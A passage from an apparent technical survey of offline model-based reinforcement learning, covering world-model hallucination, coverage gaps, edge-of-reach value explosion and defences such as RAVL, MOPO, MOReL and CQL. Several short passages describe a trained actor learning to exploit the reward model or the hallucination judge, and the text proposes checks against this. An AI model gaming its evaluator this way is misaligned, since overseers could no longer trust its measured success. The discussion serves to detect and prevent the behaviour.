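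| Insulin control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −54.7 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.07 | 9.17 |

In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step kept its actions close to the base policy's, but blood sugar drifted far out of the healthy range. Limiting changes in action probabilities did not improve on the base policy in this task or the pandemic task. Limiting changes in how often the policy visited each state-action pair worked better than the action limit in all four tasks. Limiting only state visits did clearly worse than the action limit in traffic, so not every limit on visits is better. Limiting actions and limiting visits were equivalent in a fifth test, where a language model gave single answers.

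The penalty strengths in the table are the best of several tried, and picking the best requires knowing the true reward. The agents also trained in the simulators rather than in a learned model, mostly on hand-written rewards. In a learned model, the discriminator would compare imagined visits, which contain the transition model's errors, and the actor could exploit the discriminator too. After training with such a limit, one should compare the real visits of the actor and the base policy, and check that the actor's true return is higher.

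### Lowering the reward for doubtful rollouts

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, add a judge, a network that estimates how far a generated video has departed from reality. The method builds on WoVR, the robot training system with a video model, but leaves out its later updates to the video model. For each block of eight frames, the judge gives a score $H$ between 0 and 1, and the program replaces the reward $R$ with

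$$(1-\alpha H)\,R$$

To train the judge, Chen and colleagues generated videos from the recorded actions of successes and failures, then compared them with the real frames. The target score combined image features, depth, motion and picture quality. On 50 test blocks that people had labelled, the judge had an AUROC of 0.94 (uncertainty range 0.86 to 0.99). Picture quality alone had an AUROC of 0.31, which is worse than chance, so a sharp image did not indicate a correct one.

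These are the success rates in three groups of LIBERO tasks:

| Method | Spatial | Goal | Object | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training in the model | 61.5% | 48.2% | 36.3% | 48.7% |
| Without the judge | 69.2% | 64.0% | 49.6% | 60.9% |
| With the judge, $\alpha=0.3$ | 77.2% | 61.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |

Most of the average gain came from the Spatial tasks. On the Goal tasks the judge lowered success, although a stronger penalty of $\alpha=1$ raised it to 66.2%. On a real robot, Chen and colleagues counted 32 successes in 40 trials with the judge and 29 in 40 with WoVR, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

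The formula has two weaknesses. With $\alpha=0.3$, a success that the judge rates as completely false still keeps 70% of its reward and ranks above an honest failure. The policy update then weakens the penalty further, because it subtracts the mean reward of each group of rollouts and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one rollout in a group of eight earns a reward and the others earn zero, its normalised value is about 2.5, whether the reward was 1 or 0.7. The penalty therefore has no effect unless the group also contains successes that look more reliable.

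The judge also does not reduce a false reward when the video is accurate. If the generator correctly shows the empty gripper rising, $H$ is close to 0 and the false reward is kept in full.

Training also favours false successes that the judge misses, so the actor may learn to exploit the judge as well as the reward model. The test blocks do not measure this risk, because they did not come from a policy trained against the judge. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that shared data and representations can make a model and its evaluator fail together. To check whether the actor is exploiting both, one can take its current rollouts with high rewards and low hallucination scores, replay their actions in the real environment and measure the share that succeed. If that share falls as training continues while the judge's scores stay low, the judge needs new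 examples from the current actor.

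## Finding state-action pairs that the data do not cover

Limits on the actor's visits guarantee nothing about state-action pairs outside the recorded behaviour, so it matters which pairs the data leave out. Missing pairs are easy to overlook because a state and an action can each be common in the data without appearing together.

### Familiar states with familiar actions

Suppose a robot arm carries cups to a shelf. In every recording, it keeps the gripper closed while the cup is in the air and opens it once the cup is on the shelf. The data contain thousands of states with a cup in the air and thousands of actions that open the gripper, but no example of the gripper opening while the cup is in the air. Separate histograms of the states and the actions would not show this gap.

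Let $s$ be 1 if the cup is on the shelf and −1 if it is in the air. Let $a$ be 1 if the gripper opens and −1 if it stays closed. Letting go on the shelf earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. A linear reward head predicts

$$\hat r=\tfrac12+w_s\,s+w_a\,a$$

In the recordings $a$ always equals $s$, so any two weights that add up to 0.5 fit the data perfectly. They disagree about letting go in the air:

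| Weight on state | Weight on action | Predicted reward for letting go in the air | True reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

New recordings of the same behaviour would not help choose between these heads. The two inputs are always equal, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every update. If both weights start at zero, training produces the head in the middle row, and an actor that looks one step ahead chooses to drop the cup rather than hold it.

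This mistake happens at the first step of the imagined rollout, from a real and correctly encoded state, before any error can compound.

A missing pair affects the three networks differently:

- The transition model has no example of a falling cup. It may leave the cup hanging in the air or place it on the shelf, and the rollout then continues from a scene that looks normal.
- The reward head can predict a false reward, either for the pair itself or for the state that the transition model predicts after it.
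- The critic's wrong value for the pair becomes part of the training target for earlier pairs. The error can therefore spread to pairs that the data cover well.

The transition model and reward head usually train on recorded outcomes, so a wrong prediction for a state-action pair missing from the data does not change their training targets. The critic bootstraps, which means its training targets include its own value estimates, so an error on a missing pair can enter those targets and grow as training continues.

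### Extrapolation error

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) introduced the term "extrapolation error" for unrealistic value estimates at unseen state-action pairs. The paper lists three contributing factors: the data may lack similar pairs, they may contain too few samples of a random outcome, or the training loss may give little weight to pairs that the current actor often chooses.

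Their experiments used DDPG, an actor-critic method without a learned transition model, on the simulated hopper. One agent collected data by acting in the environment, and a second agent trained on those data without acting. There were three versions:

- In "final buffer", the second agent trained on everything the first had recorded over a million steps of learning. The first agent's actions contained a lot of random noise, which made the data diverse.
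- In "concurrent", both agents learned at the same time from the same growing dataset, but only the first one acted.
- In "imitation", the second agent trained on a million transitions from an agent that had finished learning.

In all three versions, the second agent performed much worse than the first, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. In the imitation version, the second agent soon chose actions that the expert had not taken, because the critic overestimated their value.

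The concurrent version is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, but only the first could try the actions that its own critic overrated and record the outcomes. The first agent's value estimates stayed stable, while the second agent did worse in every trial.

These experiments do not separate the effect of missing pairs from the effects of the other two factors. However, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in a finite, deterministic environment, the data determine a policy's values exactly for any reward function if and only if the policy uses only recorded pairs. One recording of each pair is enough in that setting, but a stochastic environment may require unlimited recordings to give exact values.

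If the critic is a table with one entry per state-action pair, a pair missing from the data keeps its initial value. A neural network instead estimates the missing pair's value from similar pairs, so the estimate changes whenever training changes the weights.

### How an untrained value can explode

A critic with a single weight $w$ is enough to show the effect. The data contain one state-action pair, to which the critic assigns the value $Q(s,a)=w$. In the next state, the actor chooses an action that is not in the data, and the critic assigns this pair the value $1.02w$. The reward is always 0, so both true values are 0.

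With a discount of 0.99, each training round fits the recorded pair to the target

$$w\leftarrow0+0.99\times1.02\,w=1.0098\,w$$

After 100 such backups the value is 2.7 times as large, and after 1,000 it is about 17,000 times as large. The training loss does not reveal this growth, because each round fits its target exactly.

The value grows whenever the discount times the ratio of the untrained pair's value to the recorded pair's value exceeds 1. At a discount of 0.99, this happens if the critic rates the untrained pair slightly more than 1% above the recorded one. At DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, about 0.3% is enough. A negative initial weight would fall towards minus infinity in the same way, but an actor that maximizes value tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated.

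One real outcome for the missing pair can stop this. Suppose a new recording shows that the next pair ends the episode with a reward of 0. A least-squares fit to both targets then gives

$$w\leftarrow\frac{1.0098\,w}{1+1.02^2}\approx0.49\,w$$

The value now halves with every backup, and less than a thousandth of it remains after ten.

### States at the edge of the rollouts

A learned transition model lets the agent try actions that are missing from the data, but *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem of missing actions can return when rollouts are short.

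A rollout of $k$ steps provides $k$ transitions for training the critic. Each update changes the critic's value at the first state of a transition and uses the second state to compute the target. The last state of the rollout is therefore used only to compute a target. This is harmless if other rollouts reach the same state at an earlier step, but some states cannot be reached from any starting state in fewer than $k$ steps.

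Suppose rollouts start at recorded positions between 0 and 10 metres, last five steps and move at most 1 metre per step. The agent can reach positions beyond 14 metres only on the last step. The rollout then ends, so the agent can't try an action there under any policy, but the critic's targets still use the values of those positions.

Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. Let $\rho_{t,\pi}(s)$ be the probability of being in state $s$ after $t$ steps under policy $\pi$. If the environment involves no chance, $s$ is an edge-of-reach state when

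$$\rho_{k,\pi}(s)>0\ \text{ for some }\pi,\qquad \rho_{t,\pi}(s)=0\ \text{ for all }\pi\text{ and }1\le t<k$$

For random environments, a small threshold replaces zero. An error of $\epsilon$ in the value of the last state, at step $k$, can add $\gamma^{k-t}\epsilon$ to the value estimate at step $t$. With ten steps and a discount of 0.99, 91% of the error can reach the first imagined state.

The first test of this explanation used a simple environment in which the state was a point in a plane and each action moved it by a chosen amount. Rollouts started in a square, used the true transitions and lasted 10 steps, compared with 30 for a full episode. The agent improved for the first 25 training epochs, but its policy then began to head toward states whose values the critic had never learned. After about 160 epochs, the rollouts reached these edge-of-reach states and the value estimates grew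 without limit. The final policy moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge, regardless of the reward.

Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states. These were only 0.4% of the states during training, yet correcting their values solved the problem completely. This is strong evidence that wrong values at these states caused the problem, because the transitions, rewards and rollout length stayed the same.

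### Failure with perfect transitions

The main experiments used D4RL, a collection of recorded datasets for testing offline agents. The robots were the hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the running HalfCheetah. The "medium" data come from a partly trained agent, and the "mixed" data were recorded while such an agent was training. The "medium-expert" data combine data from a partly trained agent and an expert. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert.

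Sims and colleagues replaced the learned transitions and rewards with the true ones and kept the rollouts short. The comparison method was MOBILE, which subtracts a penalty where the learned model is uncertain. Their own method, RAVL, instead distrusts uncertain values:

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
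| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

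MOBILE's score fell from 115.2 to 7.7 on Walker2d medium-expert but barely changed on HalfCheetah mixed. The paper reports 72.2 ± 4.1 with the true model for both HalfCheetah medium and HalfCheetah mixed, so one entry may be a copying error. In the substitution tests described earlier, a failure with both true components points to the critic, the score, the search or the actor's training.

Switching to the true model removed both the transition errors and MOBILE's penalty, which depends on the model's uncertainty and is therefore zero with a perfect model. Without a penalty, training on Walker2d medium-expert also failed in the learned model, and the critic's values grew beyond $10^{10}$. The low scores in the table show that penalised methods can depend on their penalty even when there are no transition errors to correct, not that accurate predictions are harmful.

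Reward exploitation cannot explain values of this size. With a discount of 0.99, a constant reward of $r$ per step gives a value of $100r$, so a value of $10^{10}$ would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step. The rewards that the agent sampled in the learned model stayed below 10, so they could produce a value of at most 1,000. On Walker2d medium-expert, the sampled rewards averaged 3.96 per step, the same as the true rewards. The excess must have come from bootstrapping, although small reward errors could still have misled the actor.

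### How RAVL repairs the values

RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) trains $N$ critics and uses their lowest prediction in every target:

$$Q_n(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\min_{i=1,\dots,N}Q_i(s',\pi(s'))$$

The critics' value estimates tend to be similar where the critics have been trained and to differ elsewhere, so the minimum estimate is especially low at edge-of-reach states. An additional loss term keeps the critics from becoming too similar.

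In the one-weight example, suppose two critics both give the recorded pair a positive value $w$ but give the missing pair $1.02w$ and $0.97w$. The target uses the smaller value, so it is $0.99\times0.97w\approx0.96w$, and the value shrinks. If both critics overrated the missing pair by 2%, taking the minimum would not stop the value from growing.

In the simple environment, RAVL performed like the version with corrected values, and its critics' value estimates differed from one another far more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere. With the true model, it scored above 76 on all nine D4RL datasets tested. Ten critics were enough except on Hopper medium-expert, which used 30. The extra critics added almost no time because they ran in parallel.

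The evidence for agents with latent states is weaker. Sims and colleagues added the minimum over critics to an offline version of DreamerV2 on tasks with camera images. The average score rose from 35.5 to 37.6, with gains on the medium and medium-expert datasets and losses on the mixed ones, but scores varied widely between runs. These runs also kept the penalty for uncertain transitions.

Sims and colleagues note that learned models are very accurate on the standard D4RL tasks, which makes edge-of-reach states the main problem there. Other tasks may have both edge-of-reach states and serious transition errors, and how to balance the two concerns remains open. On three D4RL datasets, an existing penalty on transition uncertainty correlated with the disagreement between RAVL's critics, with coefficients of 0.27 to 0.49. Such penalties may therefore have worked partly because they happened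 to discourage some edge-of-reach states.

### Later evidence from longer rollouts

Ni and colleagues support the mechanism with a different remedy. They trained agents in learned models without a penalty for uncertainty and ended each rollout when ensemble disagreement exceeded a threshold. The threshold was a percentile of the disagreement on recorded pairs, so a higher percentile allowed longer rollouts. These are the average scores on 12 D4RL datasets:

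| Threshold | Average score |
|---|---:|
| 90th percentile | 22.5 |
| 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| 99.9th percentile | 69.6 |
| Maximum | 80.1 |

With the lowest threshold, scores on 16 datasets across all the benchmarks were 5 or less, and the critic's values were far above the agents' actual returns. With the highest threshold, the longest quarter of rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps in most tasks.

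Longer rollouts can help because the critic's estimate has a weight of only $\gamma^H$ after $H$ imagined rewards. For the one-weight critic with a ratio of 1.02, each backup multiplies the value by 1.0098 with one-step rollouts and by 0.97 with five-step rollouts. With 64 steps, the value would grow only if the untrained value were more than 90% too high.

Ni and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with true transitions, so this is not a direct replication. Their agents also had a memory that covered whole episodes. The threshold mattered much less on maze tasks, where the average was 43.2 with the threshold at the maximum and 32.7 at the 90th percentile.

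*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) examines the tradeoff between errors in the transition model and the bias that accumulates over repeated value updates when rollouts are short.

### Tests for missing coverage

Four kinds of test can reveal missing pairs:

| Test | Measurement | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance or density | How close a state-action pair is to recorded pairs | Differences that the encoder has discarded |
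| Ensemble disagreement | Spread of predictions from several transition models or reward heads | Errors that all the networks share |
| Critic disagreement | Spread of values from several critics | False imagined transitions on which all the critics have trained |
| Withheld regions | Error on recorded pairs kept out of training | Gaps unlike any region in the recordings |

Euclidean distance to the nearest recorded state-action pair can miss an action that was never tried in a familiar state. Suppose the latent state has 100 coordinates and a new state differs from the nearest recorded one by 0.3 in each. The distance is then 3, even if the action is identical. If the state matches a recorded one exactly but the action changes from −1 to 1, the distance is only 2, so the missing pair appears closer to the data than an ordinary new state does. It is therefore better to find the most similar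 recorded states first and then compare the proposed action with the actions taken in those states.

The test also has to check the state-action pair that enters the transition model, rather than the state the model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts that a dropped cup is on the shelf, the predicted state is close to the data even though the pair that led to it is not. The same happened in Tian and colleagues' failing plans on Wall, nearly all of which ended in familiar-looking states.

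Density estimates do not require a distance measure, but they are hard to learn when there are many continuous variables. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a generator of likely actions instead of estimating the density directly. A prediction can be correct even where the density is low, because a network may generalise correctly from distant data. The density threshold should therefore be based on measured prediction errors.

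Ensemble disagreement can detect a complete gap in the data, as Ni and colleagues showed with a choice between two slot machines. When the data contained only one machine, the networks' predictions differed about ten times as much for the other. But disagreement depends partly on the initial weights. In the cup example, training never changes the difference between the two weights, so if all weights start at random with a standard deviation of 0.01, the heads' predictions for letting go in the air have a standard deviation of only 0.014, although they are all wrong by about 0.5.

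Disagreement can also be high for pairs that are rare but present in the data. Ni and colleagues found that disagreement varied widely even on recorded pairs, so a threshold should allow for this variation. Using more networks may also help. Ni and colleagues' average score on the 12 D4RL datasets was 80.1 with 100 networks, 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with five.

Critic disagreement can find edge-of-reach states even when the transition model is perfect, in which case the members of a transition-model ensemble would all make the same predictions. But critic disagreement can miss errors in the transition model. If the model always places a dropped cup on the shelf, for example, the critics train on many rollouts containing this error and converge on a high value, although no real recording supports it.

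To withhold a region, one removes all data for a combination of states and actions from the training of every component, including the encoder. For the robot arm, this could be every recording in which the gripper opens over the left third of the shelf. Removing random frames instead would leave almost identical neighbouring frames in the training data. After training, one measures the error in the withheld region and checks whether the other tests would have flagged that region.

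This test measures real error, but the model may have data on both sides of the withheld region. Letting go in the air is a different kind of gap, and the data contain no recordings of it to withhold. The best check for that gap is a few real trials of the current actor's unusual actions, if they are safe to run.

### Can coverage predict hallucination?

Hansen and Wang (2026) tested the coverage explanation on a much larger scale in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but does not match reality, and they argue that it is primarily a problem of data coverage. They trained a 350-million-parameter reproduction of Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated control tasks and held out ten more. The full dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from all 210 tasks.

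Failures can occur at three stages. The encoder and decoder can change the scene before any prediction, for example by replacing the walls of a new maze with those of a familiar one. The transition model can ignore the action. A rollout can also drift into an impossible event, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

A simple way to test whether a model ignores actions is to shuffle them between examples and measure how much the prediction error rises. Hansen and Wang counted actions as ignored if the error rose by less than 10%. In the cup example, this test would detect a head that relies only on the state, but not one that relies only on the action.

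To predict where rollouts would fail, they computed three signals from the model itself:

- The round-trip residual is $\|\hat z-\mathrm{Encode}(\mathrm{Decode}(\hat z))\|$, where $\hat z$ is the predicted latent state. It is large if the state changes when the decoder turns it into an image and the encoder reads it back.
- Flow instability measures how much the predicted next state changes during the last steps of generating it from noise.
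- Seed variance is the spread of predictions when the model starts from different random noise but has the same history and action.

They divided each signal by the usual amount of motion in the task, because fast scenes raise all three. They measured rollout quality as the improvement in image accuracy over repeating the last frame. On about 9,000 test sequences from the training tasks, each signal's rank correlation with rollout quality was about 0.80 in absolute value.

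None of these signals measures coverage directly, and direct measures did worse. The table gives the AUROC for detecting ignored actions and rollouts that were no better than a repeated frame:

| Predictor | Actions ignored | Rollout no better than a repeated frame |
|---|---:|---:|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
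| Distance to the nearest training data | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The number of frames was barely better than chance at detecting poor rollouts, perhaps because a thousand similar frames cover little. Distance to the data was useful but clearly weaker than the internal signals. Motion alone detected poor rollouts almost as well as the internal signals did. When a scene barely moves, it is hard to predict it better than by repeating a frame, so some of the signals' success may come from dividing by motion rather than from detecting missing data.

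The results are therefore stronger evidence that the signals indicate error than that poor coverage is its only cause. For example, Schäfer and colleagues' walking model failed to reproduce the effect of friction even after training on the full range of friction. Seed variance is also less reliable in random environments, where a correct model should predict different outcomes.

*MEND* (2026) describes another detector that needs no labelled errors. It scores predicted latent states and can locate suspicious parts of the scene because errors become more concentrated as they grow. It can then move those parts towards valid latent states or save the prediction for later training. A corrected state could be valid but still wrong, for example if it shows a cup on the shelf when the real cup fell.

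### What targeted data collection achieved

Hansen and Wang first tried to improve coverage without new data. The 20 largest tasks made up 26% of all frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%, so they trained the model further while sampling every task equally often. Its improvement over a baseline that repeats a frame was on average 0.88 decibels larger than the original model's, but some of this gain may come from the extra training rather than the equal sampling.

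They then collected 50 trajectories for each of the ten withheld tasks. In the targeted version, the program imagined several action sequences and ran the one with the highest round-trip residual in the real simulator. This produces data where the model's predictions look least reliable. After further training on the new data and on ten familiar tasks, a planner used each model to control the agent:

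| Data for the withheld tasks | Improvement over a repeated frame (decibels) | Task score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| No movement | 0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.66 | 0.228 |
| Targeted collection | 3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 3.89 | 0.362 |
| All of these together | 4.02 | 0.390 |

A random policy scored 0.118. Targeted data collection reached about 90% of the score obtained with expert or human data, without needing anyone who could do the task.

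Much of the gap came from the encoder and decoder. With data from random actions, retraining only the transition model left the image measure at −11.29 decibels, while retraining the encoder and decoder as well raised it to 2.66 decibels. A coverage test that checks only the transition model could miss this gap, because the encoder may already have replaced an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one.

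Data from random actions improved the image measure by about 15 decibels but lowered the task score from 0.276 to 0.228, so better images did not always lead to better control. The planner began its search from actions suggested by a network trained to imitate behaviour, so the scores may partly depend on the behaviour it copied.

The scores are also uncertain, since they come from only three episodes per task. On the ten familiar tasks, combining all the data gave a score of 0.308, less than targeted collection alone (0.332) or even recordings without any movement (0.316). Hansen and Wang tested only simulated tasks, and they leave open whether the results would hold for much larger models or real robots with noisy sensors.

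## Choosing a defence for uncovered state-action pairs

An agent that can still act in the real environment can try an uncovered state-action pair and record what happens. With a fixed dataset, the true outcome stays unknown, so a defence can only limit the harm from a wrong prediction.

### Choosing which pairs to try

An actor that collects its own data already tries the state-action pairs whose values its critic overestimates, but it may use many trials on pairs that don't affect its behaviour.

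A trial is most useful when its result could change the actor's choice. Suppose a familiar action earns 1.0. An untried action with a predicted reward of 0.5 and an error of at most 0.3 cannot beat it, so it isn't worth a trial unless it leads to better states later on. Another untried action has a predicted reward of 1.5 and an error of at most 0.8. Its true reward could be anything from 0.7 to 2.3, so a trial could settle the choice. One way to pick trials is as follows:

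1. Run the current actor in the model from many recorded states and list the pairs that the coverage tests flag.
2. Remove pairs whose best plausible return is below that of a familiar action in the same state.
3. Set aside pairs whose worst outcome would cause damage, or make them safe to try. A robot arm can let go of a plastic cup over a cushion.
4. Try the pairs that the actor chooses most often, retrain, and start again, because the new actor will prefer different pairs.

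As in Infoprop, the range of plausible returns should be based on differences between the networks' average predictions rather than on the environment's randomness, which more trials cannot reduce. Some trials should also test actions that the actor uses often and for which the networks' predictions agree, since the networks may all be wrong in the same way.

### Keeping actions close to the data

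If no new data can be collected, the simplest defence is to forbid unfamiliar actions. Fujimoto and colleagues do this in batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). Their generator of likely actions, $G$, proposes several for the current state. A second network $\xi$ adjusts each proposal slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest value:

$$\pi(s)=\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{a_i+\xi(s,a_i)}Q\big(s,\,a_i+\xi(s,a_i)\big),\qquad a_i\sim G(\cdot\,|\,s),\quad |\xi|\le\Phi$$

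With a single proposal and $\Phi=0$, a BCQ agent imitates the recordings. More proposals and a larger $\Phi$ give it more room both to improve on them and to make errors. A behavioural prior like Dreamer 4's penalises unusual actions, whereas BCQ rules most of them out.

The agent can still do better than any single recording. If one episode contains a quick grasp of the cup and another contains a quick carry, and both episodes pass through the same state, the agent can combine the quick grasp with the quick carry. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in a finite, deterministic environment, the restricted policy does at least as well from any recorded state as the policy that collected the data.

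The proof assumes an exact list of the recorded state-action pairs. With continuous actions, the generator has to estimate which actions resemble the recorded ones, and the estimate can be wrong. In rollouts of the learned model, the generator also receives predicted states, which may be unlike any it was trained on.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Restricting actions works badly when the task requires something the recordings never show. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the rewards so that the cheetah had to jump. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new rewards. The best method that stays close to the recorded actions scored 1,070, while MOPO, which trains in a learned model, scored 4,017. The difference was smaller when a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, with 2,333 for the best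 restricted method and 2,531 for MOPO.

MOPO lets the actor leave the data but lowers the reward where the model may be wrong:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The argument for this penalty starts from an exact formula for the return gap. If the reward function is correct, then

$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)=\gamma\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\big[V(\hat s_{t+1})-V(s_{t+1})\big]$$

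The sum is over the steps of an imagined rollout. At each step, $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the model's next state, $s_{t+1}$ is the state the real environment would have produced from the same pair, and $V$ is the policy's true value. If $\lambda u$ is at least as large as $\gamma$ times the expected difference for every pair, the penalised return cannot exceed the real return.

Let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of $u$ over the policy's imagined rollouts. Yu and colleagues proved that the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest penalised return satisfies

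$$J_{\text{real}}(\hat\pi)\ge\max_\pi\big\{J_{\text{real}}(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big\}$$

The factor of 2 appears because the model can underestimate a good policy's return by $\lambda\epsilon_u$, and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again. Suppose one policy has a real return of 80 and a total penalty of 5, and another has a real return of 95 and a total penalty of 15. Subtracting twice the penalty gives guarantees of 70 and 65, so MOPO's policy will have a real return of at least 70.

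All of this depends on $u$ bounding the model's error for every state and action. In practice, MOPO uses the largest noise level that any network in its ensemble predicts, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate isn't guaranteed to be such a bound. They advise a larger $\lambda$ if $u$ is too low and a smaller one if it is too high, but a single $\lambda$ can't correct an estimate that is too low for some pairs and too high for others.

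The theory also requires a very large weight. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $u$ is the total variation distance, the weight is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 99 at a discount of 0.99. An error of 0.01 would then cancel almost the entire reward for a step. The weights used in practice are much smaller, so the guarantee no longer holds.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the original analysis also assumes the reward function is known. If the reward head is learned, $u$ has to cover its errors, and $u$ also has to cover the critic's errors at the ends of short rollouts, which RAVL addresses separately.

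### A worked choice of penalty weight

Suppose the actor has two actions to choose from. The covered one has a predicted reward of 1.0, which is correct, and an uncertainty of 0.1. The uncovered one has a predicted reward of 1.5 and an uncertainty of 0.8. Both uncertainties are in units of reward, and what happens afterwards is the same for both actions. The table gives the loss compared with the better action for two possible true rewards of the uncovered action:

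| Weight $\lambda$ | Score of covered action | Score of uncovered action | Choice | Loss if the true reward is 0.2 | Loss if the true reward is 1.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Covered | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.10 | Uncovered | 0.8 | 0 |

The choice changes where $1.0-0.1\lambda=1.5-0.8\lambda$, at a weight of about 0.71.

If the uncertainty of 0.8 were a true bound, the uncovered action would earn at least 0.7, and choosing it could lose at most 0.3 in reward. With a true reward of 0.2, the prediction is off by 1.3, so the bound fails. The weight of 1 still leads to the right choice here, but its score of 0.70 is higher than the uncovered action's true reward.

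The best weight also depends on how likely and how harmful a bad outcome is. If the true reward is 0.2 with probability $p$ and 1.6 otherwise, the uncovered action is better on average when $0.8p<0.6(1-p)$, or when $p$ is below about 43%. If the bad outcome also breaks a part worth 10 units of reward, $p$ must be below about 5%.

### Ending the rollout at unknown pairs

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, replace the gradual penalty with a hard limit. A detector labels each state-action pair as known or unknown. An unknown pair sends the imagined rollout to an extra state, HALT, from which there is no exit and where every step has a reward of $-\kappa$:

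$$s'=\begin{cases}\text{HALT}&\text{if }(s,a)\text{ is unknown or }s=\text{HALT}\\\text{model's prediction}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad r=\begin{cases}-\kappa&\text{if }s=\text{HALT}\\r(s,a)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A pair counts as known only if the total variation distance between the predicted and true next states is guaranteed to be at most $\alpha$. If rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, $\kappa=R_{\max}$ and the starting states are correct, the return in this altered model exceeds the real return by at most

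$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

This is the common form of the simulation lemma for rewards that span $2R_{\max}$. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, an $\alpha$ of 0.0001 allows an excess of about 2.

Avoiding unknown pairs can mean giving up the best policy. Kidambi and colleagues bound this loss by $\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E[\gamma^{T}]$, where $T$ is the time at which the best policy first uses an unknown pair. In the same example, the bound is 73 if $T$ is 100 steps and 1.3 if $T$ is 500. They also proved that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from the recordings can avoid a loss close to this bound.

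The practical detector trains four networks and labels a pair unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. It misses any error that all four share, so it does not provide the guarantee the theory needs.

MOPO and MOReL behave differently when a brief uncertain stretch leads to a long period of higher reward. Suppose a single step has an uncertainty of 0.8, and the ten familiar steps after it each earn 0.5 more than the alternative. With a penalty weight of 1, MOPO subtracts 0.8 and accepts the plan. MOReL rejects the plan if the step's uncertainty exceeds the threshold.

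The reward after the end of the rollout has to suit the task. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts at unsupported pairs, but with a reward of 0 from then on. This discourages the actor from visiting those pairs if it would otherwise earn positive rewards. But in a task that gives a reward of -1 per step until the robot reaches its goal, stopping early would avoid further penalties, so the actor would learn to seek out unsupported pairs. Stopping rules like Infoprop's cut the rollout short but keep the critic's estimate of the rewards that would have followed.

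### Lowering the critic's values outside the data

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) corrects the critic directly and needs no estimate of uncertainty. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the critic's usual loss:

$$\min_Q\;\alpha\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb E_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]}_{\text{actor's actions}}-\underbrace{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]}_{\text{recorded actions}}\Big)+\frac12\,\mathbb E_{D}\big[(Q-\text{target})^2\big]$$

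The new term lowers the values of actions the actor prefers and raises the values of recorded actions. Levine and colleagues explain that without the part that raises values, the critic tends to underestimate values far too much.

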